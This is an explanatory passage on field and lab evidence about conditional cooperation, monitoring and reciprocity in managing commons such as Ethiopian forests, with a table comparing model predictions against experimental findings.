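Students playing for tokens may not behave like people whose livelihood depends on a commons. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia. They measured members' conditional cooperation in an experiment and their monitoring in a survey, then compared both with the condition of the forest. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had forests in better condition, and their members put more effort into monitoring.

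The conditional cooperators among the forest users protected their trees by spending their own time on patrol to catch offenders. Tit-for-tat players would instead answer overuse by cutting more trees themselves. The patrols are closer to Boyd and colleagues' conclusion that punishing individuals works better than withdrawing cooperation in large groups. The study therefore supports the view that reciprocal people are good for a commons, but not the view that reciprocal overuse deters others from overusing it.

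Forest user groups are also more likely to organise monitoring when they have designed the rules themselves, according to *Drivers of compliance monitoring in forest commons*, which compares 15 possible influences across 177 groups.

Where reciprocity and healthy forests are correlated, either could be causing the other. People who live beside a thriving forest see restraint rewarded and may become more cooperative. The feedback models predict this, since a fuller resource raises the return on cooperation. A third factor, such as good soil or a respected village leader, might also produce both.

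Rustagi's later paper on Ethiopian forests, *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*, narrows the possible explanations by comparing kinds of tree. Cattle browse on young broadleaf trees and avoid conifers. The effects appeared only among the young broadleaf trees and were largest for the species most vulnerable to browsing, whereas better soil should have helped the conifers too. A group that owned fewer cattle would also have healthier broadleaf trees and unchanged conifers, so evidence on enforcement is needed as well. The survey and experimental data suggest that civic-minded members enforced the rules, which deterred free riding and made others more optimistic about cooperation. Rustagi concludes that a successful commons requires both formal rules and people willing to uphold them.

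### Cycles and other predictions without a test

These studies test some predictions of the models directly and leave others alone.

| Prediction | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Cooperation rises with w and with the gains from cooperating | supported in repeated prisoner's dilemmas |
| Cooperation withstands more temptation if moves determine the next game | supported by Vespa and Wilson |
| A population close enough to TFT fills the resource from any starting stock | not tested |
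| The relative speed of resource and strategy decides which outcome a population reaches | not tested |
| Restraint in scarcity needs a reward if mutual defectors pay no fine | not tested |
| Strategies and stock oscillate indefinitely | not observed |

None of these studies found lasting oscillations, and most of the designs could hardly have produced them. The oscillations that Mandal and colleagues describe need a population that revises its strategies many times while a shared stock slowly responds. Vespa and Wilson's subjects each played 15 short games, and the state started afresh in every game. Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment had no stock. The continuous-time harvesting game had one, but play moved towards steady states. The Ethiopian forests take far longer to complete a cycle than one survey lasts, so a single measurement can't distinguish a declining forest from a recovering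 one.

The closest thing to a recovery comes from an experiment by the economist James Andreoni, which Fischbacher and Gächter cite. Contributions to a public good had declined, and the experimenter caused them to rise again by announcing a restart of the game. In the models, by contrast, cooperation recovers because the scarcity of the resource has made restraint worthwhile.
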